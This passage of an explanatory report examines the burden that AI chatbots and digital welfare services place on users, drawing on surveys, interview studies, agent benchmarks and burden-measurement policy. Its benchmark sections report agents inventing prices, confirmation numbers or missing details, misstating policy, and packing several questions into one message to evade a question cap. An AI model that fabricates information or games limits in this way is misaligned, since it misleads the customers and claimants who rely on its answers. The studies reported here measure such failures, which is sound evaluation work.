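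The survey also counts the problems people had, not how much work those problems caused. Someone who ticked "needs stronger internet signal" might lose an hour a day or might have had trouble on only one afternoon.

The four categories are not very distinct. A Nigerian who asks a question in Pidgin and gets a useless answer could tick that the AI misunderstands her language, which counts as cultural and linguistic debt, or that she struggles to be understood, which counts as interaction debt. The category then depends on whether she blames the AI or herself. Two thirds of respondents had only one kind of debt, which might mean that they could tell the kinds apart, or that they stopped after ticking one box. The ranking of the four kinds partly reflects how many options each had, since cultural and linguistic debt had four and interaction debt had only one. Among individual problems, a weak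 signal and a misunderstood accent or language were about equally common.

The respondents don't represent Kenyans and Nigerians in general. Oyemike and colleagues recruited them through social media advertising and through university, professional and technology networks. About 95 percent were under 35, 85 percent had gone beyond secondary school, and 79 percent used AI every day. The researchers kept 411 of 2,327 responses after removing duplicates, suspected fraud and the few answers from Ghana and Senegal. The researchers expect the wider population to have more trouble than this group. That seems right for poor connections and limited English, but less certain for wrong answers, which daily users have more chances to encounter. The survey also has no respondents from richer countries, so it can't test the idea behind the term, that users in places AI developers had less in mind must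 do more of the work.

About 85 percent of respondents said they checked AI answers elsewhere. Google was the most common place to check (65 percent), followed by academic or other authoritative databases (24 percent) and Wikipedia (14 percent). Of people with epistemic debt, 92 percent checked, compared with 81 percent of the others. People with infrastructural debt were slightly less likely to check than others (81 percent compared with 87 percent). That difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense because checking uses the same slow connection.

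People with more kinds of debt also consulted more sources on average, from 1.5 for those with one kind to 3.5 for those with all four. Oyemike and colleagues take this as a sign that burdens compound, but the highest figure comes from only six people, and the overall correlation is weak, at 0.15. People with one, two or three kinds of debt consulted a median of one source. If that means one Google search, it may take a minute, and a careful student would do the same with a claim from any website.

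### Checking a chatbot's advice on food aid

Checking an answer takes longer when it concerns a benefit claim and the office that can confirm it has a long phone queue. Jo and colleagues interviewed ten people who had dealt with SNAP, the US food-aid program, in the previous two years and had been refused at least once. Each read a simulated refusal letter and then questioned a chatbot that the researchers had built from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual.

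The drop in learning costs was the most visible, because people could experience it during the interview. One applicant found the chatbot's explanation much more thorough than expected and understood all of it. People had not yet experienced the other savings they hoped for. They expected to avoid an hour on hold and trips to the office, and to find out which documents to send before sending the wrong ones. Some also expected to feel less watched, and one liked being able to ask questions all day without bothering anybody.

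The chatbot also created new burdens. One applicant would have phoned someone to ask whether it was safe to give the chatbot a case number, despite regularly sending the same information to caseworkers by email or similar means. Others feared that AI would apply the rules more strictly, or thought an application meant more when a person listened. Several talked as if the chatbot would decide their claim, although it only gave information. Explaining its role clearly might remove some of that worry.

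Five of the ten accepted the chatbot's answers without further checking, although the researchers had warned everyone that it could be wrong. But one applicant would have looked for the official website and then called the SNAP office. She would have spent time on the chat and still had to wait in the phone queue it was supposed to spare her.

Whether such a call saves time depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose the call takes an hour and always catches an error, and an uncaught error means ten hours of reapplying. Calling then saves time on average only if more than one answer in ten is wrong. If the chatbot links to the exact rule, so that checking takes five minutes, checks save time on average when more than one answer in 120 is wrong. Applicants asked for this kind of link. Someone who could also lose a month's food money might sensibly call even when errors are rarer than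 one in ten.

Jo and colleagues suggest that the five who didn't check may have trusted the chatbot too much. This is plausible, but they hadn't formally measured the chatbot's accuracy, so neither they nor the applicants knew how much trust it deserved. The sample also leans toward people who would find such a tool easy to use, since the researchers recruited on Reddit and nine of the ten participants had a bachelor's or professional degree. None of the participants used the chatbot for a real application.

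### Self-service in Norway, Brazil and Finland

Studies of existing self-service systems involve people whose income depends on the result. The longest fieldwork comes from Norway, where Heggertveit and Hofmann (2026) collected material from citizens and officials between 2021 and 2025 for *From Design To Distress*. They studied online applications for financial assistance, in which applicants do much of what an official once helped with. They found that burdens came from the agency's routines and people's dealings with each other, sometimes unintentionally, as well as from applicants' limited digital skills and technical faults. An earlier study of the same service, *Administrative burden in digital self-service*, found that front-line staff could also add to the burdens of applicants who turned to them for help. A better website alone would therefore not solve the problem. Heggertveit and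 Rydén, who observed people during self-service applications, are more hopeful about redesign and recommend changes based on where applicants struggled.

In 2022 and 2023, Rydén and de Andrade interviewed 12 people in Norwegian welfare offices and 12 in the offices of Brazil's social security agency. In both countries, applicants had to find the right service online, work out what it required and complete the application themselves. Brazilians also had to monitor their claims online, and staff sometimes blamed them for failing to do so. One person had called 20 times to book an office appointment because the system kept failing.

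Norwegians who got stuck turned to family, friends, other visitors, security guards and the researcher observing them. Brazilians often used *despachantes*, professional brokers who deal with public offices for a fee. One helper in Brazil described the service as charity, but added that successful claimants would have to pay a tithe to the church. In the terms of the two-column account, relatives now do the agency's saved work without pay, or helpers do it for a share of the benefit.

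Online services also made some things easier. One Norwegian said "it was easy to apply" online, but still wanted to talk to someone and found the office staff too stressed to help. A visitor to a Brazilian office felt as if she were begging for a favour, and Rydén and de Andrade note that a working online service could spare people that. Their Norwegian interviews probably understate this benefit, because they chose people whom staff had directed to self-service stations in the office and so missed those who had applied easily from home.

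In Finland, Palukka and colleagues held seven two-hour discussions with 35 people recovering from mental illness, all unemployed or on a disability pension. Participants had to supply their own device and internet connection, upload bank statements and other proof, and follow their cases online. One had neither a laptop nor an internet connection and had to get to a library five kilometres away. Another had to reapply for social assistance every month, although the agency's information mentioned decisions lasting six months. A third looked up a pension claim on the last day of its 11-week deadline and found it had vanished from the website.

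Palukka and colleagues report hardly any relief from administrative burden, though only a few older participants had trouble using digital tools. The others mostly said they didn't trust officials they never met and thought the officials suspected them of cheating. One had learned to think carefully about what to disclose, because the wrong detail could block a benefit.

But much of what these Finns disliked comes from the rules. A paper form could also require bank statements every month, and the person who paid cash for a hamburger would have had the same reason to pay cash. Digital systems could even reduce this burden, since the agency already has access to a national income register. The discussions show how it feels to be subject to these rules online, but not how much better it felt to hand the same statements to a clerk.

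### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured the burden that the older service had placed on the same people. Suppose a claim used to take the claimant six hours, including a trip to the office, and now takes her four hours at home plus two hours of her daughter's time. The total hasn't changed, but two hours of work have moved from the claimant to her daughter. An interview about the new service would record six hours of burden, and it would be easy to blame the website for all six. People's recollections can't reliably fill this gap, because they may forget old queues but remember a recent error message.

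The old service might not have survived anyway. In 2014 Brazil's agency expected 46 percent of its staff to retire, and it later moved counter staff to processing claims. Without the app, many Brazilians might have faced much longer queues.

The Danish research comes closest to a comparison over time. Madsen and Hjelholt found that compulsory self-service at first increased burdens for many citizens, and that the agencies' later changes reduced them. Whether the policy looked like a failure or a qualified success would therefore have depended on whether it was studied in the first year or several years later. The Norwegian and Finnish findings might also change if agencies there made similar improvements.

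### Where the accounts agree and differ

In Norway, Brazil, Finland and the United States, people wanted someone to tell them how the rules applied to their own case. The Danish call records are consistent with this. The agreement is fairly convincing because the services and methods differ so much. But the Nordic studies are less independent of each other than they look. Hofmann, Heggertveit and colleagues list Madsen, from the Danish study, as a member of their team in *Hvilke tjenester bør digitaliseres og hvordan*, a project funded by Norway's welfare agency.

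Failing systems were a major complaint in Brazil, and so were weak connections in Kenya and Nigeria, while the Finns complained more about suspicion and silence. Administrative burden research comes mostly from Western countries, as Baekgaard and co-authors note, so it may underrate basic technical problems.

People also disagreed about human contact. Some American applicants expected to speak more freely to a chatbot, while Finnish participants distrusted decisions by people they couldn't see. Past treatment may explain some of this disagreement. One American hoped for a neutral AI after a caseworker had recorded a false income of tens of thousands of dollars, and another valued a caseworker who had suggested a different way to prove housing costs. The first still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience.

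All of these studies miss most of the people who stay away. The African survey required respondents to have used AI, and the interviews reached people who had at least tried to claim. Rydén and de Andrade saw some Norwegians give up and leave the office, but did not find out whether they ever applied. Researchers could use tax records, as Wu and Meyer did to study who lost benefits in Indiana, to look for people who seem eligible but receive nothing, and then ask a sample of them why.

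## Benchmarks that count what an AI agent costs its user

Surveys and interviews can reveal the burden on users once a service is running. A provider could look for this burden earlier, when testing an AI agent before release, because a test conversation records every question the agent asks its user. Most tests, however, don't count those questions in the score.

### What a τ-bench score leaves out

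*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. The agent gets functions for reading and changing orders or bookings, and a written policy on what it may do. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what to request and how to behave. One set of instructions, reproduced in Steel.dev's guide *tau bench*, begins "You are patient, shy" and has the customer ask to return a portable charger, then add a bookshelf and a cycling helmet before confirming. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the state it should be in, and the agent succeeds if the two match.

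This check is fast and objective because nobody has to judge the conversation. Yao and colleagues also report how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 79 percent of attempts at the shop's tasks, but succeeded in all four attempts on only 58 percent of the tasks.

The final state gives no sign of what the customer had to do to reach it. In these two invented runs, a customer returns a helmet:

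| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the policy requires | Email address, final confirmation | The same |
| Question only the customer can answer | Refund to your card, or store credit? | The same |
| Questions the order record answers | None | Order reference, item code, price and delivery date, all in warehouse jargon |
| Replies from the customer | 3 | 7 |
| Final database | Return filed, refund to card | The same |
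| Score | 1 | 1 |

In run B the customer answers four questions that the agent could have answered by opening the order, and may have to search old emails for the reference number. Cao and colleagues likewise object that a success after 20 turns scores no lower than one after three. They ran three models on τ-bench and counted the customer's messages. On the shop's tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68 percent against 61), but its customers had to send about a third more messages per conversation (7.1 against 5.2). A provider that chose by success rate would pick Mistral despite the extra work for customers.

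An agent can also leave the database correct while giving the customer false information. Cao and colleagues used a language model to check how agents achieved each success, and found violations, such as misstating the policy or inventing a price, in 27 to 78 percent of successes, depending on the model and the domain. They read all 131 such cases from the airline tasks themselves and agreed with the language model about 95 percent of the time. The benchmark counts a correct booking as a success even if the agent makes up the confirmation number and the customer has to sort that out.

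When evaluators measure cost, they usually measure the provider's. In their survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) define cost as the money spent on the text a model reads and writes, and discuss users' time as the wait for a response. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures how efficiently agents use their tools on 191 long tasks. On this kind of measure, a customer service agent could score higher by asking the customer for a price instead of looking it up, because asking saves a tool call.

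### A price for each question

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge the agent for every question it chooses to ask. The cost of a question is

1 + e + w

where e is reading effort and w is avoidability. A language model acting as judge supplies both. For reading effort, it rates from 0 to 20 how easy the message is to understand and answer. It considers whether the purpose is clear, whether the message asks for one thing, whether it avoids jargon, whether any action it requests is concrete, and whether it is as short as it can be. Then e is 1 minus the rating divided by 20.

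To score avoidability, the judge rates how useful the answer to the agent's question is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A high rating requires that the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. Then w is 1 − rating/10. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a sensible question isn't marked down if the answer turns out not to matter.

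| | Refund to your card, or store credit? | A request in jargon for the item code |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | 18 out of 20, so e = 0.1 | 10 out of 20, so e = 0.5 |
| Usefulness | 9 out of 10, so w = 0.1 | 0 out of 10, so w = 1 |
| Cost | 1.2 | 2.5 |

A conversation's user-attention cost is the sum of the values assigned to its questions. Run A asks one clear question, for a total of 1.2. Run B asks the same question and four obscure, needless ones at 2.5 each, for a total of 1.2 + 4 × 2.5 = 11.2.

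Zhang and colleagues weigh this burden against the result by defining utility as R − λA, where R is the task reward, from 0 to 1, and A is the total burden. The weight λ is the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of burden. With λ at 0.03, run A has a utility of 0.964 and run B 0.664. The clear question is then worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 3.6 percentage points. They offer 0.03 only as an illustration, and a live service would have to find its own value.

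Each question adds at most 3 units to the customer's measured burden, however long it takes to answer. A question the customer can answer from memory adds at least 1 unit, so one that requires searching the attic for a receipt counts at most three times as much. The scale therefore suits short chat questions much better than requests for evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested the cost measure against human judgment by having two professional annotators compare pairs of transcripts. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75 percent of the answers in which they picked a side. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be between 65 and 85 percent. The researchers had also selected pairs whose costs clearly differed.

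Avoidability accounted for nearly all of this agreement, reaching 74 percent on its own. Reading effort alone reached 57 percent, which could be chance, but it differed so little within the pairs that the study could hardly have detected an effect. The results are reasonable evidence that needless questions make a conversation look tiring, but there is not much evidence yet that this measure of reading effort matters. The annotators also only read the conversations, which is less tiring than taking part in them.

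### What a limit on questions saved

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models in four domains: the shop and the airline from τ-bench, technical support for phones, and a shopping site. They changed the simulated users so that each began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per conversation. The researchers then capped the number at one, two or three. Once an agent reached the cap, the test software blocked further questions and prompted it to proceed with reasonable defaults.

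| Questions allowed | Cut in user-attention cost | Task reward kept | Share kept of the reward that asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column understates the loss from the caps, because agents that couldn't ask anything still earned about 35 points out of 100, compared with 49 for agents with no limit. Asking added only 14 points, and agents limited to one question lost half of that gain. On the shopping site, where an agent can ask about size, colour and price in one message, a single question kept 93 percent of the gain from asking, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the other three domains.

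Whether a cap on questions helps users depends on how much they value their attention. The questions that a cap of three prevents would have earned only about 1.8 points per unit of burden on the user, so users who would give up more than 1.8 points to avoid a unit of burden are better off with the cap. Agents could evade a cap by packing several questions into one message. They did this somewhat more often under the tightest cap, but the number of individual questions still fell by 68 percent.

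Some models gained much more from each question than others. In phone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from asking, while GPT-6-Astra, a much newer model, asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A better agent can therefore both save users effort and solve more of their problems, without any cap. Instructing agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by only 16 percent.

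Zhang and colleagues also gave agents a record of everything the user had said and had them check each question against it before asking. Under the same caps, this reduced the burden on the user by another 13 percent and lowered reward by less than one point. The agents dropped 20 percent of their least useful questions but only 5 percent of their most useful ones.

### The exchanges that cost nothing

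The main measure exempts any exchange that the provider's policy requires, such as proving one's identity or confirming a change, so that agents aren't penalized for a policy they didn't write. But these exchanges are often the compliance costs that burden users most. Without a cap, agents made 3.4 exempt requests per conversation, compared with the 2.8 questions they chose to ask.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results, counting each exempt request as one unit. The savings from the caps fell from 73, 52 and 36 percent to 38, 27 and 17 percent, and the further saving from memory fell from 13 to 4.5 percent. Even GPT-6-Astra, which asked few questions of its own in phone support, sent about 12 exempt messages per conversation. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes these tasks as letting the user operate tools too, as in real technical support, so many of the 12 messages were probably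 steps for the customer to carry out.

A flat penalty still doesn't distinguish a small request from a large one. A request for the letter that took Nadia four unpaid hours to get would count as 0 under the main measure and 1 unit in the recalculation, less than the 1.2 units for asking where to send a refund. A provider would learn more from separate totals for the questions the agent chose to ask and for what the policy requires, with the second measured in users' time. A better agent can reduce the first total, but substantially reducing the second requires changing the rules or the data the agency uses.

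One way to measure the procedure itself is to put an AI agent in the user's place. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Beyond Task Completion*, built TUINAUT, which does this for terminal programs, which people operate by keyboard in a text window. It counts the agent's key presses and the tokens, or small pieces of text, that the agent produces while reasoning. In one task, adding a line to a card, the agent averaged 46 key presses and 61,400 tokens with a program that showed the new text but never confirmed saving it. With a program that confirmed the change, it needed 14 key presses and 1,500 tokens. The agent finished the task every time with both programs.

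Six experienced terminal users did the same 84 tasks as the agent. Tasks that took the agent more key presses also tended to take people more, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and tasks on which it reasoned longer tended to take people more time (0.62). An agency could use a similar method to compare two drafts of an online form before any claimant has to fill one in. But the agent was a poor guide to which tasks people failed, with a correlation of 0.35 that could be zero, so the method is weakest at predicting where applicants would give up. The six programmers also differ greatly from a typical group of benefit claimants, and Hu and colleagues did not measure confusion or accessibility.

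### Saving questions by guessing

Penalizing questions gives an agent a reason to guess. Suppose it can guess a customer's answer correctly 97 percent of the time, and a clear question would make it certain. Asking adds 3 points to the expected reward, but Zhang and colleagues' illustrative penalty for a question is 3.6 points, so the agent should guess. Guessing is sensible when the choice is about gift wrapping. But if the agent is guessing whether a bonus counts as a regular wage, three claimants in a hundred wrongly lose their benefit, and a benchmark that scores every failure as zero gives this error the same score as a gift-wrapping mistake.

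Measuring the burden of an agent's questions also doesn't capture the questions it should have asked but didn't. Each task on the shopping site hid about seven of the shopper's requirements, and agents with no cap uncovered only 31 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missed requirements were a bigger problem there than excess questions. Checking questions against memory lowered the share uncovered under the caps from 28 to 23 percent, because agents treated options on a product page, such as the available waist sizes, as the shopper's preferences.

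*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents ask the questions they need to. Its 516 tasks take place in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify, and each leaves out something only the user can supply. For example, the user may have bought several shirts and want to return one of them, the requested size may be out of stock, or the price may have risen enough to need the user's approval. An agent passes only if it completes the task and asks every necessary question, so it fails if it guesses correctly instead of asking.

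The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 42 percent, but completed 78 percent when it had the missing information from the start. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding out what to ask. In some failures, the agent noticed that a detail was missing and invented one.

AppWorld-UL does not penalize unnecessary questions, since Chen and colleagues thought a question outside their list might still be reasonable. As a result, run B's agent would do as well as run A's. User-attention cost complements the AppWorld-UL score, because an agent that guesses scores badly and one that asks about everything has a high attention cost.

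### Training an agent to spare its user

Developers can also include users' effort in the signal that trains an agent. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, where they trained agents to find the parts of a program that need changing and to research hard questions. They had a language model make precise task descriptions vague, which cut the programming descriptions from an average of 194 words to 11. A simulated user kept the full description and answered the agent's questions from it.

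Sun and colleagues sort those questions by the effort they demand:

| Effort | What the user has to do | Effect on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give an answer that is in the full description | A bonus of 0.05 if every question is of this kind |
| Medium | Think about it, then say "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | Find out, for example by reading documentation or searching the code | −0.5 per question |

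A conversation counts as high-effort if any question in it does. It also counts as high-effort if the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. Without this rule, an agent that never asked questions would have a perfect record on effort. The automated check that stopped Nadia's benefit asked her no questions, yet it took nine hours of her time. But a conversation still counts as low-effort if the agent asks one easy question and then gives a wrong answer.

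The penalties are steep. A perfect solution earns about 1, and one high-effort question takes away half of that, whereas the largest possible penalty for a question in Zhang and colleagues' scheme is 0.09 at their illustrative penalty rate. However, Sun and colleagues restrict each attempt's reward to between 0 and 1 when they update the agent, so an attempt that fails completely loses nothing more if the agent also pestered the user.

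Training on these signals changed how the agent treated its simulated user. These are the results for the programming task:

| | Accuracy in finding the right code | Conversations with low effort only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39 | 44% |
| Trained on task success alone | 57 | 42% |
| Trained on success, effort and user preferences | 56 | 76% |

Training on success alone made the agent much more accurate but didn't reduce the burden on users, as one would expect when the objective leaves that burden out. Adding user effort and preferences to the objective barely reduced accuracy and raised the share of low-effort conversations, though by less on the research task, where it rose from 38 to 48 percent. The agent also learned when to ask questions. On the programming task, the share of conversations with vague descriptions in which it asked rose from half to all, while it still seldom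 asked when the description was precise.

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 tasks each. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, the same model before training 3.45, and GPT-5 3.79. In 79 percent of cases, they thought the trained agent asked about the right number of questions. But it also asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although it had asked a negligible number of these in simulation. Some participants complained that it asked too many questions, or questions that were too general, or that it went in circles when they didn't have a detail it asked for. So people preferred the trained agent to the untrained one, but probably not because it required less effort from them.

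### Simulated users have nowhere else to be

Nearly all of these results, apart from that study's, depend on simulated users, who behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start, resembled each other more, and objected less when a conversation went wrong. They also often gave agents better ratings than people did.

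*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on the shop's tasks could also vary by nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The study recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If these speakers have to rephrase their requests more often, as many of the Kenyans and Nigerians whom Oyemike and colleagues surveyed may do, a simulated test will miss extra work that falls mainly on them.

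Some simulated users don't follow their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which tests simulated users separately from agents, gives the example of one that volunteers a name with "I'm John Smith, by the way." The agent then has one less question to ask, through no skill of its own. Cao and colleagues found conversations in which the simulated customer approved an action and ended the chat in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action. Some of these conversations counted as successes by accident.

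The instructions given to a simulated user can reverse a result, even when the user follows them. Under the tightest cap, checking questions against memory raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points with τ-bench's original instructions. As Zhang and colleagues say, nobody knows which instructions are closer to how real customers behave, so a provider should test an agent with both.

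Developers can fix leaks and vary the instructions, but it is harder to simulate what a user loses by answering questions. A simulated user answers the tenth question as readily as the first and has no other commitments. In one AppWorld-UL task, a man has sent the user money for shopping, but the amount doesn't match the total price. When the agent points this out, the simulated user says she will ask her brother and gives his answer in the same message. A real brother might be at work until the evening, so the user would have to break off, remember to ask him, and return to a conversation that might no longer be open.

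A designer could program simulated users to leave after a set number of pointless questions. That number should come from observing when real people leave, but little chatbot research provides it.

### After the conversation ends

These benchmarks score one conversation at a time, but many problems take several. If a test included Nadia's second chat, it would count a question about her bonus as necessary, because her earlier answer wouldn't be part of that conversation. The memory that Zhang and colleagues added has the same limit, since it lasts for one session. So an agent could make a user explain the same thing every week and get a good score each time.

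A test that followed the whole case would need measures that none of these benchmarks has:

| Missing measure | What it would have recorded for Nadia |
|---|---|
| Time until the problem is solved | Seven weeks |
| Contacts needed for one problem | Three chats |
| Work outside the conversation | About nine hours, mostly on papers and the letter |
| Time spent without a date for the decision | Seven weeks |
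| Whether the user gave up | No, though she had to borrow the rent |

Researchers could simulate part of this with a test that spreads one case over several sessions, makes the user wait between them, and counts the time it typically takes to obtain each document. The test could also require the agent to tell the user what will happen next and when, then check whether the agent was right. Researchers would have to follow real users to learn what share of people give up and who they are.

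Evaluators also need to follow real users long enough to catch an agent's wrong guesses. An agent upgraded to ask fewer questions would look better immediately, but some of its mistakes would surface only months later, when a customer checked a bill or an agency demanded its money back.

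## Ways to put users' costs into targets, objectives and law

A provider that already runs a service can measure more than a benchmark can, because its records cover real people's cases from start to finish. Nadia's benefits office had records of when it stopped her payment, how often she contacted it and how many times she sent her payslips, but it had never put them together.

### What to count

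| Measure | Where a provider can find it | How it could make the figure look better |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first need to solution | The date the problem arose and the date it ended | Closing the case early and opening a new one |
| Repeat contacts about one problem | All of a person's calls, chats and visits together | Giving each contact a new case number |
| Documents requested twice | The list of what the person has already sent | Asking for a slightly different document |
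| Time users spend correcting the provider's errors | Decisions it later reversed, and what users did to get them reversed | Recording a reversal as "new information from customer" |
| Outcomes for people who gave up | Cases that went quiet, followed up by phone or in other records | Treating silence as satisfaction |

Timing has to start when the need arises, which for Nadia was the day the payment stopped. She had already spent two hours on the letter before she opened the first chat.

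Elapsed time and working time also need separate totals. Nadia waited seven weeks and worked for about nine hours. At $20 an hour, the nine hours come to $180. Applying that rate to all seven weeks would give $23,520, which is absurd because she spent most of that time on the rest of her life. An hourly rate is the wrong measure for the wait, but the weeks still matter because she had no benefit and no date for receiving it.

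An auditor can catch most of the tricks in the table by sampling people instead of cases and following everything that happened to each person over, say, six months, so that a new case number makes no difference. For errors, someone outside the team should read a sample of reversed decisions and judge who made the mistake in each.

A provider can report what percentage of the people who start get a solution within a fixed time, so that those who give up are still counted. If 100 people start, 60 get a solution within two weeks, 20 get one later and 20 give up, the two-week figure is 60 percent. More people giving up can't raise it. The figure shouldn't reach 100 percent, since some people find out that they aren't eligible or no longer need help.

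### Medians, slow cases and groups

Suppose a service takes every user 20 minutes, and the provider then adds a bot. Of every 100 users, 90 still need 20 minutes, but the bot misreads the problems of the other ten, who now need 80 minutes each.

The median is still 20 minutes, so a report giving only the median would show no change. The mean rises to 26 minutes, which looks like a small increase for everyone. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 of 100 users finish, rises from 20 minutes to 80 and shows that the service has become much worse for some people.

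None of these figures shows who those people are. If the bot fails at random, a user it fails today will probably be fine next time. But suppose 20 of the 100 users speak English as a second language and all ten failures are among them. Their average rises from 20 minutes to 50, while nobody else's changes. A provider therefore also needs results broken down by language, disability, age and channel. It may already have some of these details, and it can ask a voluntary sample of users for others.

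A target for the 95th percentile of waiting times lets a provider neglect the slowest 5 percent of cases. An office that had to keep that figure under 30 minutes could leave four people in every 100 waiting indefinitely and still meet the target. A simple check is to have a senior manager regularly read the cases that have been open longest.

### Burden hours, cost models and sludge audits

Governments have counted some of these burdens for decades. Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions generally has to estimate how long answering will take, invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office. The estimate is the number of people multiplied by the time per response and the number of responses each person gives a year. A half-hour form that 200,000 people fill in twice a year comes to 200,000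 burden hours a year.

The estimate should include reading instructions and searching for records. But it covers only requests for information, so it mostly leaves out time on hold, visits to correct the agency's mistakes and weeks without an answer. In 2022 the budget office told agencies to consider learning and psychological costs too.

The act has a poor record of reducing paperwork. In 1995 Congress set yearly goals for cutting the government-wide total of paperwork hours, but the total rose. In recent years it has been around ten billion hours, much of it for taxes. The estimates are still useful because anyone can look up the figure for a form and dispute it. An agency has a reason to guess low, since a form that seems quick is easier to defend. It could time nine people, which is few enough to need no approval, to see whether a form estimated at 15 minutes actually takes about 40.

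Dutch officials developed the Standard Cost Model in the early 2000s to estimate what it costs businesses to provide the information that rules require. The model multiplies an hourly rate by the hours a task takes, the number of businesses that do it and the number of times each does it per year. A two-hour report that 5,000 firms file four times a year costs €1.6 million at €40 an hour. The Dutch government used the model to pursue a 25 percent cut in these costs, and the European Union later adopted the same target. Officials reported large savings, but many Dutch businesses said they had noticed little difference.

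One likely reason is that the model assumes a normally efficient business that complies fully, so it leaves out people who misunderstand the form or give up. Officials can also claim savings by abolishing a report that hardly anyone filed. Asking a sample of firms how long they actually spent before and after the change would expose such claims. A Dutch version of the model for citizens counts hours and out-of-pocket expenses separately, so nobody has to put a monetary value on people's time.

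A sludge audit, which Sunstein proposed for companies and universities as well as governments, examines one process from the user's side. Auditors record and time each step, note where people wait, repeat themselves or drop out, and ask whether each obstacle has a purpose. The government of New South Wales, Australia, has a standard method for this. Audits can find waiting and confusion not counted in burden hours, but the evidence that they improve services comes mostly from agencies' own before-and-after estimates, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway. A provider can also get a flattering result by choosing an easy process or having experienced staff walk through it. To prevent this, auditors can choose processes that attract many complaints and appeals, and watch first-time users go through them.

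The British government's AI Studio uses the idea of administrative burden when designing services, before there is anything to audit. Webb describes how the studio turns each box and arrow in Halling and Bækgaard's diagram of burden into a prompt for a new feature. One prompt is to consider how an AI agent could reduce the loss of autonomy people feel when they deal with the state. The diagram also includes differences between citizens, which could remind designers that a feature may help confident users most.

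This approach helps a team come up with ideas but gives it no way to score them. Two features that both reduce learning costs look equally good even if one saves a minute and the other an afternoon. The team could also describe any feature as reducing some cost. To choose between ideas, it would have to estimate how many minutes each would save, and test whether users still save that time after counting the time they spend checking the agent's advice.

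Webb cites an estimate that people in the UK spend 15 billion hours a year on personal administration, worth £200 billion, or about £13 an hour. Anyone who converts hours into money has to choose such a rate, and the choice can determine whether a new bot looks worthwhile.

### Six minutes for two dollars

Suppose a bot saves the provider $2 per case and costs the average user six minutes, as in the example above. If an hour of users' time is worth v dollars, the net benefit per case is

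2 − v/10

With a million cases a year, the provider saves $2 million and users lose 100,000 hours. The saving equals the loss if users' time is worth $20 an hour. Users lose more than the provider gains if their time is worth more than that, and less if it is worth less.

Economists often value time at a person's wage. Here that gives:

| User | Hourly wage | Cost of six minutes | Net benefit of the bot |
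|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | $80 | $8.00 | −$6.00 |
| Office worker | $30 | $3.00 | −$1.00 |
| Cleaner | $12 | $1.20 | +$0.80 |
| Unpaid carer | $0 | $0 | +$2.00 |

All four lose the same six minutes, and the provider keeps the $2 in every case. But software that maximized net benefit would send the consultant and the office worker straight to a human and leave the cleaner and the carer with the bot. A benefits office, whose users mostly have low incomes, could justify much longer delays than a private bank.

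Wages can help predict who would pay to skip a queue, but they are a poor guide to how much a delay hurts, because losing $12 is harder for a cleaner than losing $80 is for a consultant. Valuing everyone's time at a single rate is fairer, and it is simpler because the provider doesn't have to know what anyone earns.

People will still disagree about the rate, but they may not have to settle it. Suppose the provider could instead use a bot that hands people over to a human after one failed attempt. It saves only $1.50 per case, but everyone takes 22 minutes. This bot is better than the original if an hour is worth more than $7.50, and better than no bot if an hour is worth less than $45. So someone who values an hour at $15 and someone who values it at $40 should both prefer this bot.

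### A price, a cap or publication

A provider or regulator can use these numbers to put a price on users' time or cap the time each user spends, or it can publish them without attaching any reward.

At a price of $20 an hour, the net benefit is zero for the original bot and 83 cents for the one with the quick handover, so the provider should choose the quick handover. A cap of 30 minutes leads to the same choice, because ten users in 100 take 80 minutes with the original bot. If the provider only has to publish the times, the original bot is still more profitable, and the provider will change it only if customers, journalists or officials react.

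A price on users' time gives the provider a reason to save every minute, but it treats an hour from one person as equal to one minute from each of 60 people. It also allows very long delays if they save the provider enough. A cap on delays protects the person with the longest delay, but a provider that meets it has no reason to cut a delay from 29 minutes to five.

A rough cap can do better than a weight on users' time that is far too low. In the benefits-office model, software that gave users' time a tenth of the correct weight reached a true value of 2.11, out of a possible 3.22. With a cap that guaranteed users at least three units, the true value would be 3.04 even if the software otherwise optimized only for speed.

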